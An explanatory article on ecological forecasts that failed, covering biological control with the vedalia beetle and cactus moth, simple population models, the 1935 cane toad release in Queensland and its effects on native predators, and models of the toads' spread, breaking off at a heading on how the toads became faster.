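# Ecological interventions that simple models failed to predict, from biological control to species introductions

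## Biological control, species introductions and the forecasts behind them

An introduced species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to a region new to it. Ecologists call it invasive if it spreads there without further help and does damage. Many introduced species never become invasive. About 25 kinds of prickly pear and related cacti, all native to the Americas, have established themselves in Australia. In *The Conquest of Prickly Pear*, Dodd (1941) counted two of them as very serious pests and several others as noxious weeds. The rest are introduced but not invasive.

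People sometimes introduce one species to control another. As early as 1762, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bug That Saved California*, the French East India Company shipped mynah birds from India to Mauritius to control locusts. The modern practice, classical biological control or biocontrol, means releasing a natural enemy (the agent) from a pest's native range to suppress the pest (the target) permanently. *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions* sets out the premise that a pest thrives abroad because it left its enemies behind, so reuniting them should bring it back under control. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* describes the usual sequence, in which researchers trace the pest to its area of origin, survey its enemies there, bring candidates into quarantine, test what else they attack, and then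 rear and release the ones that pass. An agent that establishes itself keeps breeding and spreading, and is hard to recall.

Quarantine tests measure an agent's host range, the set of species on which it can feed and complete its development. The Australian entomologists who worked on prickly pear used starvation tests. They shut each candidate insect in with a plant of economic value and rejected any species that bred on it, even one that ate only prickly pear in the wild. Any effect of an agent on a species other than its target is a non-target effect. Host-range tests can reveal direct effects, in which one species acts on another without an intermediary, as a caterpillar does on the plant it eats. They reveal little about indirect effects, which pass through a third species. For example, cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that reached the Galápagos Islands in 1982, harms native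 plants directly, and Hoddle points out in *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos* that it may also harm the native animals that depend on those plants for food and shelter.

### Two early successes

The same scale insect, native to Australia, appeared in California around 1868 and by 1886 was ruining the young citrus industry in the south of the state. Charles Riley, chief entomologist of the US Department of Agriculture, reasoned that natural enemies kept it harmless in Australia and sent an assistant, Albert Koebele, to find them. Koebele's first three consignments contained 129 living vedalia beetles, a kind of ladybird, which a colleague put on a tented citrus tree in Los Angeles in the winter of 1888–89. By 12 June 1889 growers had received 10,555 of their descendants, according to UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale*. By the end of that year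 Riley no longer considered the scale a factor in Californian citrus growing. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 carloads in a year.

Prickly pear covered about 10 million acres of eastern Australia in 1900 and at least 60 million (24 million hectares) by 1925, half of it dense. That year the board responsible for controlling it imported 2,750 eggs of an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus and rot it. Within a year the board had 2.54 million eggs, and between 1928 and 1930 it distributed 3 billion. The last big area of original pear in Queensland collapsed in 1933. Dodd, who had led the programme, estimated that Queensland lost more than 95% of its cactus and that 22 million acres (8.9 million hectares) of once-dense pear land had been taken up for settlement by 1941. Other tallies support the scale of his estimates.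 The National Museum of Australia's *Prickly pear eradication* reports that 80% of infested land in Queensland and 50–60% in New South Wales had been cleared by 1933, and the Queensland Department of Primary Industries' *The prickly pear story* reports that almost 7 million hectares were available to 1,165 settlers by 1932.

In both cases, the results differed from what the people in charge had expected. Riley thought a parasitic fly was the most promising enemy of the scale, and told Koebele to try others as well. There was already better evidence in New Zealand, where the vedalia beetle had arrived by chance and cleared the scale from nearly the whole Auckland district in about two years. Koebele reported this after stopping there on his way home, by which time the first beetles were already at work in Los Angeles. The Australian board had planned to establish several insects that together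 might slow the cactus, and Dodd told his audience that "certainly no one anticipated" that one species could do so much. The forecasters correctly expected insects to help control the pests, but misjudged which insect would be most effective or how large the effect would be. Because the surprises were welcome, they did not harm the method's reputation. According to the National Museum of Australia, the historian Peter Griggs has speculated that the prickly-pear result encouraged the release of cane toads in Queensland in 1935.

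The wider record is more mixed. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* (Mills, 2018) gives failure rates of 74% for 2,384 agents released against insects and other arthropods, and 62% for 449 released against weeds. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* (Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues, 2025) counts by pest instead, and reports partial or complete control of 283 of about 400 targeted invasive species, or roughly 70%. The two sets of figures are compatible because a programme may try several agents before one works. Gutierrez and colleagues also cite only ten cases with negative outcomes, which is few for more than 2,000 agents. However, that count can include only the harms that somebody noticed, and Mills observes that field studies after a release have had very little support.

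### What a coarse model is

A coarse model tracks a few quantities of a system and treats everything else as fixed or negligible. Riley's argument was one in words, with two quantities in it, the scale and its enemies. The simplest one in mathematics is the logistic growth equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population size, t is time, and dN/dt is the population's rate of change. The constant r is the growth rate per individual when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/r years. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops, which the University of Sheffield's *Single population models* interprets as the result of competition between members of the species.

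Prickly pear can serve as a worked example, with the infested area as N. White, in *Cactoblastis cactorum and Opuntia stricta*, gives 5 million hectares in 1905 and 25 million in 1925, and judges that the plant was probably nearing its carrying capacity, K. White gives no figure for K, so this example assumes 30 million hectares. Under logistic growth, the ratio N/(K − N) rises exponentially at the rate r. The ratio rose from 5/25, or 0.2, in 1905 to 25/5, or 5, in 1925, so r = ln(25)/20, about 0.16 a year. Over the next ten years the ratio would grow 5-fold, to 25, which gives a forecast for 1935 of 30 × 25/26, or about 29 million hectares.

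Setting K to 40 million changes the forecast to 34 million, so the guess about K matters, but either figure means a country full of cactus. Run backwards to 1900, the first version gives about 2.5 million hectares of pear, while Dodd reported about 4 million. A forecaster in 1925 might have accepted errors of that size. But the equation left out the moth, which had destroyed most of the plants by 1934.

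To put one in takes a second equation. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down a pair for a predator and its prey, which serve equally well for an insect and the plant it eats. With the logistic limit kept for the prey, they read:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

P is the number of predators, and a is the attack rate, the fraction of the prey that one predator removes per unit of time. The conversion rate e is the number of new predators produced per unit of prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. The prey population grows as before, minus the prey eaten, while the predator population grows in proportion to the prey eaten and shrinks as predators die.

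Predator numbers hold steady only when eaN = m, so the prey settle at N = m/(ea), provided that this is below K. This value doesn't depend on r or K, so a vigorous weed on good land ends up at the same level as a feeble one on poor land, and the extra growth only supports more insects. The equations therefore predict that if the agent searches well and dies slowly, the weed will stay rare permanently, with enough surviving to sustain the agent.

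The equations also describe how the system gets there. When the pest starts out far above its eventual level, the agent multiplies past its own eventual level, eats most of its food and starves. The pest then recovers and the cycle repeats on a smaller scale. Something like this happened in Queensland. Between 1931 and 1933 the moth exhausted its food and its caterpillars died in enormous numbers. The cactus soon grew back and looked as formidable as the original infestation, but by 1935 the moth had it under control again. White describes the system as settled at low densities across Australia, but with wide local swings as new patches of cactus spring up and moths eventually find them.

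That is a fair success for two equations, although nobody used them to predict it at the time. Mills judges that population theory has contributed little to the success of biocontrol, partly because it concentrates on the equilibrium a system might eventually reach, while practitioners need to know whether an agent will establish itself and how much it will suppress the pest. *Stable coexistence of an invasive plant and biocontrol agent* (2005) likewise notes that biocontrol studies rarely use models that couple the plant to its herbivore. Most forecasts behind real releases have been verbal, such as "this insect eats that weed". These forecasts hold at least as much constant as the equations do, and their assumptions are harder to identify.

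The equations rest on four assumptions. Each species' traits are constant, so it neither evolves nor changes its behaviour. Only the named species exist. The strength of their interaction, a, is the same in every place and at every density. The environment is also constant, since r, K and m do not respond to weather or soil. The cactus moth violates the last two assumptions even in Australia, where it has been most successful. White reports that on poor soils the cactus produces sap so thick with mucilage that the larvae drown in it, and that nitrogen fertiliser makes the plant vulnerable again. Further south, temperature limits the moth and more of the cactus survives.

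### Four questions for a failed forecast

A forecast of this kind can fail in at least four ways, and may fail in more than one at once. For each, it also matters whether the information that would have corrected the forecast existed when it was made, and whether the forecaster could reasonably have obtained it.

A forecast can fail when something it treated as constant changes. In New Zealand, an introduced parasitoid, an insect whose young develop inside a host and kill it, at first controlled the Argentine stem weevil. Mills recounts that the weevil evolved resistance in as little as seven years and that control is now failing. This resistance lowered a in the notation above. The environment can also change while the species stay the same. Californian growers disrupted the vedalia beetle's control of the scale when they sprayed DDT in the 1940s and other insecticides in later decades.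 Hoddle records that the pest rebounded to damaging levels each time.

A forecast may also fail because it omits an interaction between species. The logistic curve for prickly pear is a simple example, because it includes no herbivore. The harder cases involve a third species that nobody thought relevant, connected to the target or the control agent in a way no one had considered. A starvation test will not reveal this connection, since it puts one insect with one plant. Assessing a forecast therefore requires checking which species the forecaster considered and whether the one that mattered was among them.

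A forecaster may identify the right species and the right links between them without knowing how strong those links are. The Australian board knew that *Cactoblastis* ate prickly pear, and its staff studied how fast candidate insects bred and how much injury they did, but the result still astonished them. With two species, a wrong value of *a* puts the pest at the wrong level. With many species, the error can be worse, because one species may affect another through several routes that pull in opposite directions, and the net result depends on which is stronger. Ecologists set out these strengths in a table called the community matrix. Any forecast that rested on who eats whom therefore also depended on how well anyone knew the strengths of those links.

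A forecast also depends on where and when its evidence was gathered, which may be a laboratory cage, another country, or a few unusual years. The cactus moth passed its tests in Australia, which has no native cacti, and has since reached North America, which has a great many. The cottony cushion scale in California is a milder example. According to UC Riverside, the parasitic fly that Riley favoured would by itself have controlled the pest in the citrus districts of 1890, which lay where the fly does well. Citrus later spread into the hot, dry interior, where the beetle provides most of the control, so a trial on the coast alone would not have predicted the result inland.

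Local evidence is sometimes available. Before releasing the vedalia beetle in the Galápagos to control cottony cushion scale, researchers there tested it in quarantine on 16 insect species, including the natives they thought most at risk, and concluded that it posed no significant threat to them. Releases began in 2002. In 2009, Hoddle and his colleagues checked the results with field surveys and large walk-in cages. They found the scale suppressed on many native plants and no attacks on other insects.

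## The release of cane toads in Queensland, 1935

In 1935, sugar-industry entomologists released the cane toad (*Rhinella marina*, or *Bufo marinus* in older works) in Queensland. They ran no test comparable to the one researchers ran on local insects before releasing the vedalia beetle in the Galápagos. The toad did not control its target pest, and it poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat it. It lives on the ground, can weigh more than a kilogram, and is native to a range running from southern Texas to South America.

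### The evidence from Puerto Rico

Farmers began growing sugar cane commercially in Queensland in the 1860s, and by the 1880s white grubs were causing serious losses. The grubs are the larvae of native beetles (up to 13 species, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*) and kill the cane by eating its roots. In 1900 the state government set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations. By 1935 its entomologists had spent about 25 years working out the beetles' life cycles and trying insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and native insects. Some methods showed promise but cost too much, and others did not work.

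Puerto Rican growers had a similar problem, and the island's authorities introduced the toad in the early 1920s to deal with it. The study that made the toad's reputation came in 1931, when Raquel Dexter collected 300 toads from 18 places in the cane-growing lowlands and measured the contents of their stomachs by bulk. Wolcott summarises her results in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now*. Scarab beetles, the family that includes the cane grubs, made up 43.3% of the food. Millipedes were a quarter, weevils a sixth, and mole crickets, another cane pest, a fortieth.

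The 43.3% figure overstates the toad's value to growers because it includes beetles that do cane no harm, such as a species that feeds on decaying matter and made up 12.0% of the diet. The May beetles, whose grubs damaged the cane, made up a little over a quarter. Another 5.1% was a wasp that parasitises the harmless species, so there was already evidence that toads eat the natural enemies of beetles as well as beetles.

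Another limit of a diet study is that it measures the share of a toad's food that is beetles, while control depends on the share of beetles that toads eat. To calculate the second from the first, a forecaster would need to know how many toads and beetles there were and how much each toad ate.

The evidence that the toad controlled the grubs came from comparing cane fields before and after its introduction. In 1934, Wolcott reported in *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* that the grubs had gone from a major pest to a rarity in less than ten years. Growers on the south coast could now take repeated crops from the same roots, which the grubs had made impossible. He acknowledged that cane varieties and other factors had also changed, but he held the toad "almost entirely responsible".

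Some of his later observations support him. A luminous click beetle became scarce in the moist lowlands, where toads had been plentiful, but stayed common in the mountains, where there were few. This suggests that toads could reduce an insect population. The click beetle was not a pest, and Wolcott regretted its decline, so this is also an early record of a non-target effect.

### The decision and its critics

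Dexter presented her results in 1932 at an international congress of sugar-cane technologists in Puerto Rico. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist from Hawaii, was so impressed that he shipped about 150 toads home. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau also attended and recommended the toad to his own industry. According to a press report quoted in Miller's *Toad Army Lands* (2012), Queensland growers heard that the toad would probably thrive in north Queensland because it had adapted well to other tropical countries. They also heard that it would rarely meet useful insects, because it fed at night and most of them were active by day. They were told there was no evidence that it would do any harm, but nobody had looked for any in Australia.

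The story had spread by then. *Nature* ran a notice in 1934 headed "Toads save sugar crop", and Science News published *Giant Toad Kills Grubs; Saves Puerto Rican Sugar* (1934) the same year. In March 1935, a cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Sugar Cane Pests* (1935) described the bureau's plan to breed the toads and release the first generation in the infested areas, with no mention of testing them.

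On the night of 1 June 1935, the bureau's entomologist Reginald Mungomery, Pemberton and a colleague drove around the suburbs of Honolulu and caught 102 toads on people's lawns, 51 of each sex. One male died on the voyage, which explains why some accounts give 102 toads and others 101. The Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad* records that the survivors reached Gordonvale, near Cairns, on 22 June and laid eggs on 1 July in a netted pen with a pond. On 19 August, Mungomery and his assistant released 2,400 of the young toads.

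An article in The Conversation reports that Australia's national science body, CSIR, the sugar industry, the Queensland government and eventually the prime minister all endorsed the cane toad. The import met quarantine regulations, and the Commonwealth government approved it. These endorsements added little evidence, because they appear to have rested on the same few overseas reports. Griggs (2005), in *Entomology in the service of the State*, found no sign that the bureau's entomologists had checked before the release whether the toads ate the Queensland beetles. Mungomery published a survey of the toad's feeding habits in 1936, when it was already breeding in the wild.

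In 1934 Mungomery had warned that a false step in biological control might be disastrous "through the upsetting of the whole biological balance". *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2014) opens its account of the toad with this passage. He had also worked at the Commonwealth Prickly Pear Laboratory, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science's *Mungomery, Reginald William*. Yet the sugar bureau ran nothing equivalent to the prickly-pear programme's starvation tests, even though a toad eats a far wider range of food than a cactus moth.

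Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was the only public opponent of the release. In September 1935 he met his friend Pemberton, who was passing through Sydney and praised it. Froggatt replied in print that a toad "immune from enemies, omnivorous in its habits, and breeding all the year round" might become as great a pest as the rabbit or the cactus. Other scientists accused him of "an incurable bias".

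He had more success with the federal Department of Health, which banned further releases. By 29 November growers were protesting that they had already released thousands of young toads around Gordonvale and Innisfail. Queensland's agriculture minister and premier took the matter to the prime minister, Joseph Lyons, who lifted the ban in September 1936. Since the toad was already established, even a permanent ban might only have slowed its spread.

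Froggatt had the same facts as the toad's supporters but drew a different conclusion, because he asked what else an adaptable animal with a broad diet would do once it arrived. He correctly warned that it would become a pest. However, his argument was about how numerous the toad would become, and its poison did the greatest harm to wildlife.

### Why the toads did not control the beetles

A toad can eat a cane beetle only while the beetle is on the ground, but the grubs live in the soil and the adults fly. In Puerto Rico the adults spent the night in trees and returned to the soil early each morning, so toads could catch them as they left and as they returned. The greyback beetle, north Queensland's most serious cane pest, instead spends about 14 days after emerging from the soil moving between the trees where it feeds and rests, and it returns to the ground to lay its eggs.

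This difference was known before the release. Miller found it in a Rockhampton newspaper article from around the time the toads arrived. The writer concluded that the toad's success would depend on how long the greyback stayed on the ground, and thought that only further observation could settle this once the toad had "established itself in numbers", by which time it would be too late to change course.

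The Puerto Rican reports were evidence about the toads' attack rate, *a* in the predator–prey equations, on one kind of beetle, and the Queensland bureau assumed that the rate would be similar for another. If the toad had eaten only greybacks, it would have died out. The equations imply that a predator dies out if *eaK* is less than *m*, because even the largest possible population of prey cannot feed it. But the toad eats almost any insect it can catch, so it multiplied whether or not it could reach the greybacks. A generalist predator can therefore persist even when it fails to control the pest it was introduced to eat.

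Bell conceded in 1947 that the toad "had not been of much use in attacking cane beetles", though he credited it with success against another insect, the cane beetle borer. The state's agriculture department was still claiming that toads had greatly improved the beetle situation. Mungomery did not mention the toad in his 1950 review of the bureau's entomological work. Cane grubs remain major pests. *Transcriptomics Reveal Several Novel Viruses from Canegrubs* reports 19 damaging species in Australia. Growers now control the beetles with insecticides, according to The Conversation's *The toad we love to hate*.

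Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, were the first to measure the toad's effect on the sugar crop. They compared output before and after the release and found no significant increase. They suggest that toads may even have helped the crop's pests. Toads eat ants and poison monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles. They may also have increased the number of cane-eating rodents, which can eat toads without ill effect. The resulting losses would have cancelled out any benefit from toads eating beetles.

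The evidence for this is thin. Ward-Fear, Brown and Shine (2020) made their data public as *Sugar crop yield vs cane toads*, a file of less than 11 kilobytes, and describe it only as historical. Such records cannot show what the same fields would have produced without toads, and sugar output also depends on weather, cane varieties and the area planted. A rise too small to reach statistical significance is equally compatible with a modest benefit and with no effect. If there was no effect, the greyback's habits are enough to explain the failure without the indirect routes. Shine and colleagues offer these routes as a possibility, and testing them would require counts of ants, lizards, rodents and grubs in cane fields with and without toads.

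Wolcott's case for the toad in Puerto Rico has a similar weakness. He too compared conditions before and after its introduction, in fields where growers had also made other changes, and he had no exact figures for the earlier period. The toad may well have controlled May beetles there, since their habits exposed them to it, but how much it contributed is uncertain.

### Poisoned predators

The toad defends itself with bufadienolides, toxins it secretes from glands in its skin. They disrupt the pump that moves sodium and potassium across heart cell membranes, and a large enough dose stops the heart. The entomologists in Honolulu knew to avoid the glands when they picked up the toads.

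Australia has no native toads, so most of its frog-eating animals had never encountered cane toad toxins. *Isolation breeds naivety*, a 2013 paper cited by Shine and Phillips, traces Australian monitor lizards' lack of immunity to a mutation of four base pairs in their DNA. When the toads reach a new area, a large lizard mistakes one for a frog, eats it and dies. A predator killed by its first toad cannot learn to avoid them, so losses can be rapid.

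The yellow-spotted monitor, one of the largest lizards in northern Australia, declined by more than 90%, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*. Most of its populations show no sign of recovery, including some that have lived alongside toads for decades. Researchers also recorded mass deaths of freshwater crocodiles in 2008, and toads have killed many snakes and northern quolls, cat-sized carnivorous marsupials.

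People noticed some of these deaths early on but misread them. In 1947 Bell described the toad as a snake killer, which had greatly reduced the number of snakes "generally at the sacrifice of its own life", and he counted this in its favour. Officials who tested the toad's effect on other animals used farm animals. They caged toads with hens for long periods and correctly concluded that poultry were safe, but they did not test the danger to lizards. Offering a toad to a few captive native predators would have been a simple test in 1935, and the bureau had toads in a pen for eight weeks. The first survey of the toad's effects on native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the release.

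The deaths of large predators then affected the animals they ate. Yellow-spotted monitors dig up and eat the eggs of pig-nosed turtles, and in 2006 Doody and colleagues reported that fewer nests were lost after toads killed the lizards. Feit, Dempster and colleagues (2020), in *A trophic cascade initiated by an invasive vertebrate*, found that the toad's arrival changed the make-up of whole reptile communities. (A trophic cascade is a chain of effects that starts with a change in the predators and passes down the food chain.)

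Toads also affect other species by eating them or competing with them. Boland reported in 2004 that they raid the nests of rainbow bee-eaters, birds that nest in burrows. *Interacting biocontrol programs* (2013) reported that toads slowed the breakdown of cowpats by dung beetles, which Australia had imported for that purpose, so one biocontrol agent was interfering with another.

### Forecasts of collapse that were also wrong

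The toad did not devastate native wildlife in general, as it would have been reasonable to expect after these losses, and many species escaped such harm. Shine and Phillips write that scientists have done "an abysmal job" of predicting the toad's future, including its impact as well as its spread.

In 2003 Phillips, Brown and Shine assessed the danger cane toads posed to Australian snakes, many of which eat frogs. Eight years later the same three researchers reported that field data from tropical Australia did not support the predictions from laboratory studies. Laboratory tests can establish how much toxin a snake survives, but the effect on a population also depends on how often wild snakes attack toads, how large those toads are and what else is killing or feeding the snakes.

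The toads' effects also varied between places. Freshwater crocodiles died in large numbers at some sites, but Somaweera and Shine reported in 2012 that toads had no such impact on the crocodiles of Lake Argyle, in the north-west. A forecast for one of these populations based only on the other would have been wrong.

Some animals changed their behaviour. In experiments, the common planigale, a tiny marsupial predator, and a native frog quickly learned to avoid toads. For these animals, a first encounter can be unpleasant without being fatal. BlueSci's *Something to declare* describes crows and kites that flip toads over to avoid the poison glands, and water rats that cut out the edible organs and discard the toxic ones. The water rats prefer very large toads, and 75% of the carcasses that researchers found came from the largest 3% of the toad population.

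Evolution may also have played a part. In 2006 Phillips and Shine reported rapid adaptive change in black snakes that live alongside toads. A forecast that treats a predator's vulnerability as constant would miss such change. But this kind of selection works by killing the more vulnerable snakes, so a population can recover only if enough of the others survive.

Toads have affected the two big monitor lizards differently over the long term. Both species decline when toads first arrive, but the lace monitor of eastern Australia remains common at many sites that toads colonised long ago, while the yellow-spotted monitor persists in areas with toads but is still rare there. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports prey-choice trials at 41 sites that tested how strongly each species avoids toads. The lizards are close relatives with similar diets, so a forecast that grouped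 them as large frog-eating lizards would have been right about the first few years but wrong about the following decades for one of them.

The toad's overall harm is also hard to estimate. Few people counted native animals before it arrived, and according to The Conversation, Shine has cautioned that its effects are sometimes difficult to separate from natural fluctuations in poorly understood ecosystems. In *Invasive species control*, Shine and Doody blame poor communication for much of the argument between biologists and the public over the toad's impact.

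### Controlling the toad and training its predators

Local groups have collected and killed toads by hand for years. *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* concludes that removing adults has little effect on its own, but may work when combined with measures against eggs and tadpoles. Toad tadpoles release substances that suppress younger toads developing in the same pond, and *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads* proposed in 2012 that managers could use chemical signals between tadpoles to target toads while sparing most native species.

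The next step was to test chemical suppression outdoors. *Field trials of chemical suppression of embryonic cane toads* (2020) explains that laboratory studies often produce large, clear effects that weaken in the field, where the weather varies, the animals are genetically diverse, and predators, parasites and competitors interfere. It therefore recommends trials in semi-natural conditions before any trial across a landscape. The sugar bureau released the toads in 1935 without any such intermediate trials.

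In 2010 the Australian government judged that no method was ever likely to control toads across the whole continent. Much of the research now aims to protect the most vulnerable species instead. One technique, conditioned taste aversion, involves feeding a predator a small toad, or toad meat, dosed with something that makes it ill. The animal survives and associates the taste or smell of toads with sickness. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine reported in 2010 that this training improved the survival of an endangered predator, the northern quoll. The training has to come before the toads arrive, because a large wild toad would kill a quoll before it could learn to avoid them, so managers need a reliable forecast of where the toads will go next.

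## Forecasts of how far and how fast cane toads would spread

Between 1981 and 2008, ecologists made five forecasts of the area that cane toads would eventually occupy in Australia. Most agree about the north and east but differ about the cooler south, where most Australians live. Early forecasts of how fast the toads would spread assumed a constant speed, but the toads crossing the tropics sped up, partly because they evolved to travel further.

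### The five forecasts

Three of the forecasts used correlative range models, which relate records of a species to the climates where it was found and then identify other places with similar climates. Van Beurden's 1981 forecast used a simple kind, a climate envelope, which counts a place as suitable if every climate variable there falls between the lowest and highest values at which the species occurs. According to *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010), van Beurden took these values from the range that toads then occupied in Australia. The toads were still spreading, so the envelope could describe only the climates they had already reached.

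Floyd's unpublished 1983 forecast used the temperatures that eggs and tadpoles can withstand, not the places where toads had been recorded. It treated those tolerances as fixed and ignored the adults. Kearney and colleagues later used Floyd's measurements to calculate that eggs and tadpoles could develop across most of southern Australia, apart from Tasmania and very high ground. Breeding temperature alone therefore sets almost no southern limit on the mainland.

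In 1996, Sutherst, Floyd and Maywald forecast the toad's spread in Australia with the program Climex, which combines a species' physiological limits with records of where it lives. They used records from the toad's native range as well as from Australia, which assumes that toads tolerate the same climates in both places. Their map roughly matches van Beurden's in the north and east.

Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *The cane toad's (Chaunus [Bufo] marinus) increasing ability to invade Australia*, fitted a statistical model to the toads' Australian range at the time and updated it as the toads advanced. They forecast that toads would occupy more than 2 million km² and 76% of the coastline, including substantial parts of Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria (quoted in Butler 2007, *Cane toads to invade 2 million square kilometers of Australia*).

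A year later, Kearney, Phillips and colleagues published a mechanistic range model in *Modelling species distributions without using species distributions*. Such a model computes where a species can live from its measured physiology, without using its recorded locations. Theirs ruled out most of Victoria, the south-west of Western Australia and the south of South Australia.

### Why a correlative model has to extrapolate

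Urban and colleagues used logistic regression. A simple version, with temperature as the only variable, is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂T²

Here p is the probability that toads live at a site and T is the site's temperature. A computer chooses b₀, b₁ and b₂ to make the recorded presences and absences as likely as possible. The squared term allows the probability to rise to a peak and then fall, since toads can be too cold or too hot. Full models add similar terms for rainfall, humidity and the seasons.

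The data constrain these numbers only over the temperatures at which someone has looked for toads. If the coldest surveyed site averages 18°C, two curves may agree at every surveyed site but differ greatly at 14°C, and the records cannot show which is right. Adding variables makes the problem worse, because a place's temperature and rainfall may each occur at surveyed sites but never together. Kearney and colleagues think this is why some correlative models predicted toads in southern Australia, where the climate combines conditions that no Australian toad had yet encountered.

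Absence records are also hard to interpret while a species is still spreading, because toads may be missing from a site either because they cannot live there or because they have not arrived yet. Elith and colleagues tested four statistical methods on 1,183 presence records and 451 absence records. Methods that performed alike in the current climate gave widely different maps for a changed climate. To reduce the errors, the researchers gave more weight to isolated records and compared the toads' sites only with country that toads could already have reached. They also wrote software that maps how far the conditions at each place fall outside those in the data. They warn that agreement between several models does not guarantee a correct forecast, since all of them may wrongly assume that the species has finished spreading.

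### A forecast that the invasion was nearly over

Models based on the climates of the toad's native range implied that the Australian invasion was nearly over. Urban and colleagues reported that their forecast range was about three times as large as a native-range projection, which puts that projection at roughly 0.7 million km². The toads already occupied about 1.2 million km². They had moved into places with minimum temperatures below 5°C and others with maximum temperatures above 37°C, outside the climates of their native range.

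The area that Urban and colleagues classed as suitable for cane toads grew mostly in the decade before their study, and mostly in hot regions. The same method would have given a much smaller forecast ten years earlier. Refitting the model kept it consistent with the toads' advance, but the forecast therefore grew after the toads had moved.

Ecologists distinguish a species' fundamental niche, the conditions in which it could survive, from its realised niche, the part it actually occupies. Competitors, enemies or a mountain range can keep a species out of places whose climate would suit it, so records from the native range may show only the realised niche. A niche shift occurs when an introduced species occupies new climates. Urban and colleagues offered two explanations for the toad's shift. Australia may lack the enemies that confined toads at home, or the toads at the invasion front may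 have evolved greater tolerance of extremes.

Kearney and colleagues disputed that the toad's fundamental niche had changed. Their calculations, based on measured physiology, covered the toad's whole current Australian range without assuming that its tolerances had expanded. However, they timed the hopping of Australian toads caught about seventy years after the introduction, which weakens their argument because the measurements would include any change in tolerance that had already evolved.

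Later work supports the idea that the toads have evolved somewhat. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* found that the effects of temperature and water loss on toads' performance differ between parts of Australia, and between Australia and the native range. *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses* compared the DNA of 93 native and invasive toads. None of the genetic variants that showed signs of selection for wetter or drier habitats in native toads showed such signs in Australian toads.

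Behaviour and farming also help toads to live in dry country. Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Desiccation Risk Drives the Spatial Ecology of an Invasive Anuran*, radio-tracked 44 adults in semi-desert and found that they chose daytime shelters cooler and damper than random sites nearby. *Cane Toads on Cowpats* reports that toads in cattle country also use the water farmers provide, and that their skin's permeability to water has changed in ways that help in arid regions. A climate map leaves out shelters and cattle troughs, so a place that looks too dry on the map can still support toads.

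### How the mechanistic model works

Kearney and colleagues began with a toad's body temperature. For each hour of an average night in each month, and for thousands of points across Australia, their program solved a heat balance:

Q(solar) + Q(infra-red in) + Q(metabolism) = Q(breathing) + Q(evaporation) + Q(infra-red out) + Q(convection) + Q(conduction)

The left side of the equation is the heat that a 150 g toad gains from sunlight, its surroundings and its own metabolism. The right side is the heat it loses through its breath, its skin, radiation, moving air and contact with the ground. The program finds the body temperature at which the two sides are equal, using thirty-year averages of temperature, humidity, wind and cloud. The model allows activity only at night, so the sunlight term is zero while the toad is active. Because toads have wet skin, evaporation cools them strongly, in the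 calculations to as much as 5–6°C below the air temperature.

Next, the researchers measured how temperature affects toads' speed by timing them over a 2 m track at five temperatures. Average speed rose from 0.3 km an hour at 15°C to a maximum of 2.2 km an hour at 30°C, then fell steeply. By extending the fitted curve, they estimated that toads cannot hop below 13.7°C or above 37.4°C. From the hours between those limits, they calculated that toads could be active for 3,591 hours a year in the far north and none in the far south.

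Toads sit still for most of their active hours, so the model also needed the fraction of the time that they move. The estimate, a median from 89 radio-tracked toads, was 3.84%. On the fitted curve, a toad whose body stays at 22°C hops at about 0.9 km an hour. Over 3,591 hours a year, that gives 3,591 × 0.9 × 0.0384, or about 124 km. The published results for the north range from 50 to 130 km a year. The forecast speed depends heavily on the fraction of time spent moving. The middle half of the tracked toads moved between 1.4% and 6.8% of the time, which would change the result in this example to 45 km and 220 km.

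The model then simulates eggs and tadpoles in a breeding pond, represented as a cylinder 90 m across and 30 cm deep, which is typical of ponds toads use in northern Australia. Each month the pond gains water from rain and runoff and loses it by evaporation. A second heat balance determines its temperature. Eggs develop between 17.5°C and 34.5°C, and tadpoles between 19°C and 38°C.

A month counts towards the breeding season at a given place if adults can move at least 5 m a night, the pond holds more than 1 cm of water, the eggs can hatch, and the tadpoles can develop within three months. Adding up these months for each place gives a map of the length of the breeding season. The toad's whole known range fell within the predicted area, and its south-eastern inland edge closely followed the line where the season lasts three months.

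The map also shows that drying ponds limit the toads inland, while cold nights limit them in the south by leaving adults too little time to move, feed and find mates. Tadpoles could survive in the south, so Floyd's forecast, which considered only the young, could not have predicted that limit.

The inland limit is the less certain of the two. Its predicted position depends on the assumed size of the pond and its catchment, about which Kearney and colleagues had little information. The model also uses average rainfall, which does not reflect the extreme variation in the Australian interior, and it includes rain-filled ponds but not farm dams. Kearney and colleagues regard it as better at identifying places where toads cannot live than at proving that they can live elsewhere.

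Near the north-western front, the model gave a potential movement of 60–65 km a year, and the measured rate of advance was 30–78 km a year. Near the southern limit, the model gave as little as 0.5 km a year, and the measured rate was about 1.1 km. The model reproduced the large difference between the two fronts, but the observed range in the north-west is wide and the southern prediction is about half the measured rate. The comparison is also loose, because the distance a toad can travel in a year is an upper limit on how far it moves in one direction.

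### How the toads became faster

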